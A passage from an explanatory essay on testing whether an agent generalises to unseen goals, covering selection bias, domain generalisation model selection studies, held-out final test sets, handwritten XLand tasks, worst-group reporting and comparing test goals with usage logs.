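These comparisons become unreliable if the developers use the 27 goals to choose between designs. Suppose they build 20 versions of the toolbar, all with a true average of 5.6 clicks on the pair. The measured averages differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 clicks. The best of the 20 will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations below the true average, or about 5.04 clicks. If the developers report that version's score, the share retained appears to rise from 33% to 64%, even though the toolbar is no better.

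Real improvements can also mislead. If the developers see that the toolbar hides the pink backpack too early and adjust its training until it no longer does, it may still hide the red backpack after white shoes. The score on the original pair would then be weak evidence of how the toolbar handles other unfamiliar pairs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) measured how much these choices can matter in image recognition. They trained models on several collections of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a collection left out of training. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this problem. For each method, they tried 20 combinations of settings and chose among them in three ways. The table shows results for ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the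 same prediction rule in every training collection.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld images from the training collections | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| Each training collection in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% |
| Images from the test collection | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% |

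On the coloured digits, IRM leads by 11.7 points if the researchers use images from the test collection to choose settings. Its lead disappears if they use withheld images from the training collections instead. A paper that doesn't explain how the researchers chose settings could therefore report a large advantage that nobody could obtain without the test data. On average across all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however the researchers chose settings.

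Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They don't consider choosing settings on the test collection a valid way to benchmark. If researchers report such results anyway, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend labelling them clearly and limiting access to the test data. Practice still varies. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) doesn't use the test collection to make any choices. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, mainly does the same but also reports results selected on the test data, with a warning that they may be too optimistic.

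In the table, leaving out whole training collections gave worse results than ordinary validation, although it looks closer to real use. The coloured digits account for about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference in the average. Zaveri (2026) tested the idea more carefully in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, using test results from two image datasets to design a selection rule. The rule shortlists the 16 best of 64 combinations of settings by ordinary validation, then picks the one with the highest and most even accuracy on left-out training collections. Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to two datasets not used to design it.

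On average, the rule's choices were 0.097 points more accurate than those of ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. They were more accurate on five test collections and less accurate on nine, although all 14 scored higher on the rule's own criterion. This result gives no good reason to use the rule, though it doesn't show that the rule is useless.

The results also suggested that a shortlist of eight may work better than a shortlist of 16. When the rule picked a combination that ordinary validation had ranked between second and eighth, it won five times and lost three. When it picked one ranked ninth or lower, it lost all six times. Because the idea came from these test results, the same datasets can't confirm it. In a later analysis, Zaveri repeatedly picked the best of ten rules on three datasets and applied it to the fourth. The chosen rules had done at least as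 well as ordinary validation on the three datasets used to choose them, but they averaged 0.425 points worse on the fourth. Four datasets are too few to settle the matter, but the analysis shows how easily a rule can look better on the data used to choose it.

### One set for development and another for the final test

Developers can still use shifted goals to improve the toolbar if they keep a second set for the final test. *WILDS* does this with wildlife photographs, using separate groups of cameras for training, choosing settings and final scoring. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a similar approach and states its assumption that models that do well on one shifted set will also do well on another.

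For the toolbar, the pair of blue shoes and a pink backpack could serve as the development set. To claim that the toolbar handles unfamiliar pairs, the developers should keep several other pairs sealed until the final test. A broader claim needs a different kind of final set, such as goals with more changes than any in training, because design choices that help with pairs may not help with longer goals. The development set will be a weaker guide to performance on this final set, so a disappointing result is more likely, but a pass would be more informative.

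Before opening the final set, the developers should fix the training method, the settings, the number of training runs and the passing score. They should then report the result whatever it is. If it leads them to change the toolbar, the opened set becomes another development set, and they need new goals for the next final test.

### Goals written by other people

A generator of test goals usually misses the same kinds of goals as the generator that produced the training goals. People can write goals that neither would produce. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind used both generated and handwritten tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a huge range of games. They used one set of generated tasks to steer training and a second, fixed set for testing, and they excluded any game or world from the first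 set that was too similar to those in the second. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept these out of all training. The agent received its goals directly and didn't have to infer them.

The handwritten tasks revealed failures that generated tasks could not. In some of them, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. The training worlds never contained a place without a way out, and the agents fell into the chasm and got stuck.

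Another task shows the value of a reference policy. The agent never earned any reward on a few percent of the generated test tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that these tasks were impossible, usually because they required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. One handwritten task looked similar because the agent had to get another player onto a certain floor, but this player was following the agent, so the agent could have led it there. The agent failed at first, then succeeded consistently after about 30 minutes of extra training on an easy version of the task. Without that training, evaluators could easily have dismissed the task as impossible.

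The researchers gave the agent the same 30 minutes of extra training on a range of handwritten tasks, and its average reward rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. A new agent given only those 30 minutes reached 9%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the higher score. The retrained agents are close to reference policies, but each specialised in a single task, so comparing against them is stricter than the comparison proposed for the toolbar.

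The XLand team wrote these tasks itself, knowing how the environment and the training worked. Goals from outside the project would provide stronger evidence. The toolbar's developers could ask game designers to describe characters they want, without showing them the training goals, and have somebody else keep the list until the final test. If the designers prefer matching colours or particular themes, their goals would also test whether the toolbar can make use of a person's taste. Before the test, somebody should also check that each goal is possible, because developers who remove "impossible" goals afterwards may be tempted to remove the ones their toolbar failed.

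### Repeated splits and the worst group

One withheld pair could be unusually easy or hard, and one training run could be lucky. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times, with new data splits, starting weights and settings. In 11 of the 14 test collections in Zaveri's final test, whether the new selection rule's choice beat the ordinary rule's choice depended on the random training seed.

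More seeds can't make up for too few splits, just as more episodes can't make up for too few goals. Suppose the toolbar's developers withhold ten different pairs, one at a time, and train three policies for each. Training a separate reference policy for every run would bring the total to 60 runs. Training three reference policies on all 243 characters and reusing them for every pair would bring it to only 33. Langerak and colleagues report about 36 hours of training for their toolbar, so 33 runs would take around 50 days on one similar machine, or five on ten machines.

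An average over the ten pairs can hide serious failures. A mean share of 33% could come from a toolbar that retains about a third of the benefit on every pair, or from one that retains 90% on three pairs and about 9% on the other seven. The second toolbar would be almost useless to many people. In an example from *WILDS*, a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. *DGSAM* (2025), a study of image recognition, reports the standard deviation across test collections beside the mean, which also shows uneven results but not which groups did badly.

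The lowest of many noisy scores will look bad even if the agent serves all groups equally well, so the developers can retrain with new seeds and test the worst pair again before drawing conclusions about it. A single impossible goal also makes the minimum useless for comparing agents, so Stooke and colleagues scaled the scores by the best that earlier agents had achieved and reported a range of percentiles. Between the second and fifth generations of training, the median rose from 79% to 112%, while the 10th percentile rose from 23% to 82%. Most of the progress was on the games where the agent had scored lowest, and the median alone would have understated it.

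### Tests for a stated use

A sceptic can object that no finite set of splits represents every goal people might bring. Even if the toolbar passes tests on many pairs, longer goals and handwritten characters, the next user may want something different. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a related point that each method for handling new image collections assumes something stays the same between training and use, and nobody can test that assumption in advance. They compare this to a scientific theory, which can pass many tests without being proved.

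The objection is right about any claim that an agent can handle unseen goals in general, but developers rarely need to make that claim. They can state the intended use, such as "designers creating characters from these 15 items", and choose test goals to match. After release, they can compare those goals with what people try to do.

Suppose the developers ask users in 500 logged sessions what they wanted, and 40 of the answers fit none of the kinds of goal in the test. The test then leaves out about 8% of the goals in use, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If all 500 answers had fit, the developers could be 95% confident that the test left out less than about 0.6%. These figures assume that the sessions are a random sample and that each comes from a different user.

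Logs are biased because people stop asking for things that a program does badly. A designer who has given up on making matching outfits with the toolbar won't appear in the log as wanting them. Interviews with people who stopped using the program can fill part of this gap. People's goals also change over time, so the developers need to repeat the comparison.

If the logs contain a common kind of goal that was not in the test, the simplest response is often to train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. Once the developers have trained the toolbar on goals of that kind, those goals no longer count as a shifted test, and the developers have to find other kinds for the next test.
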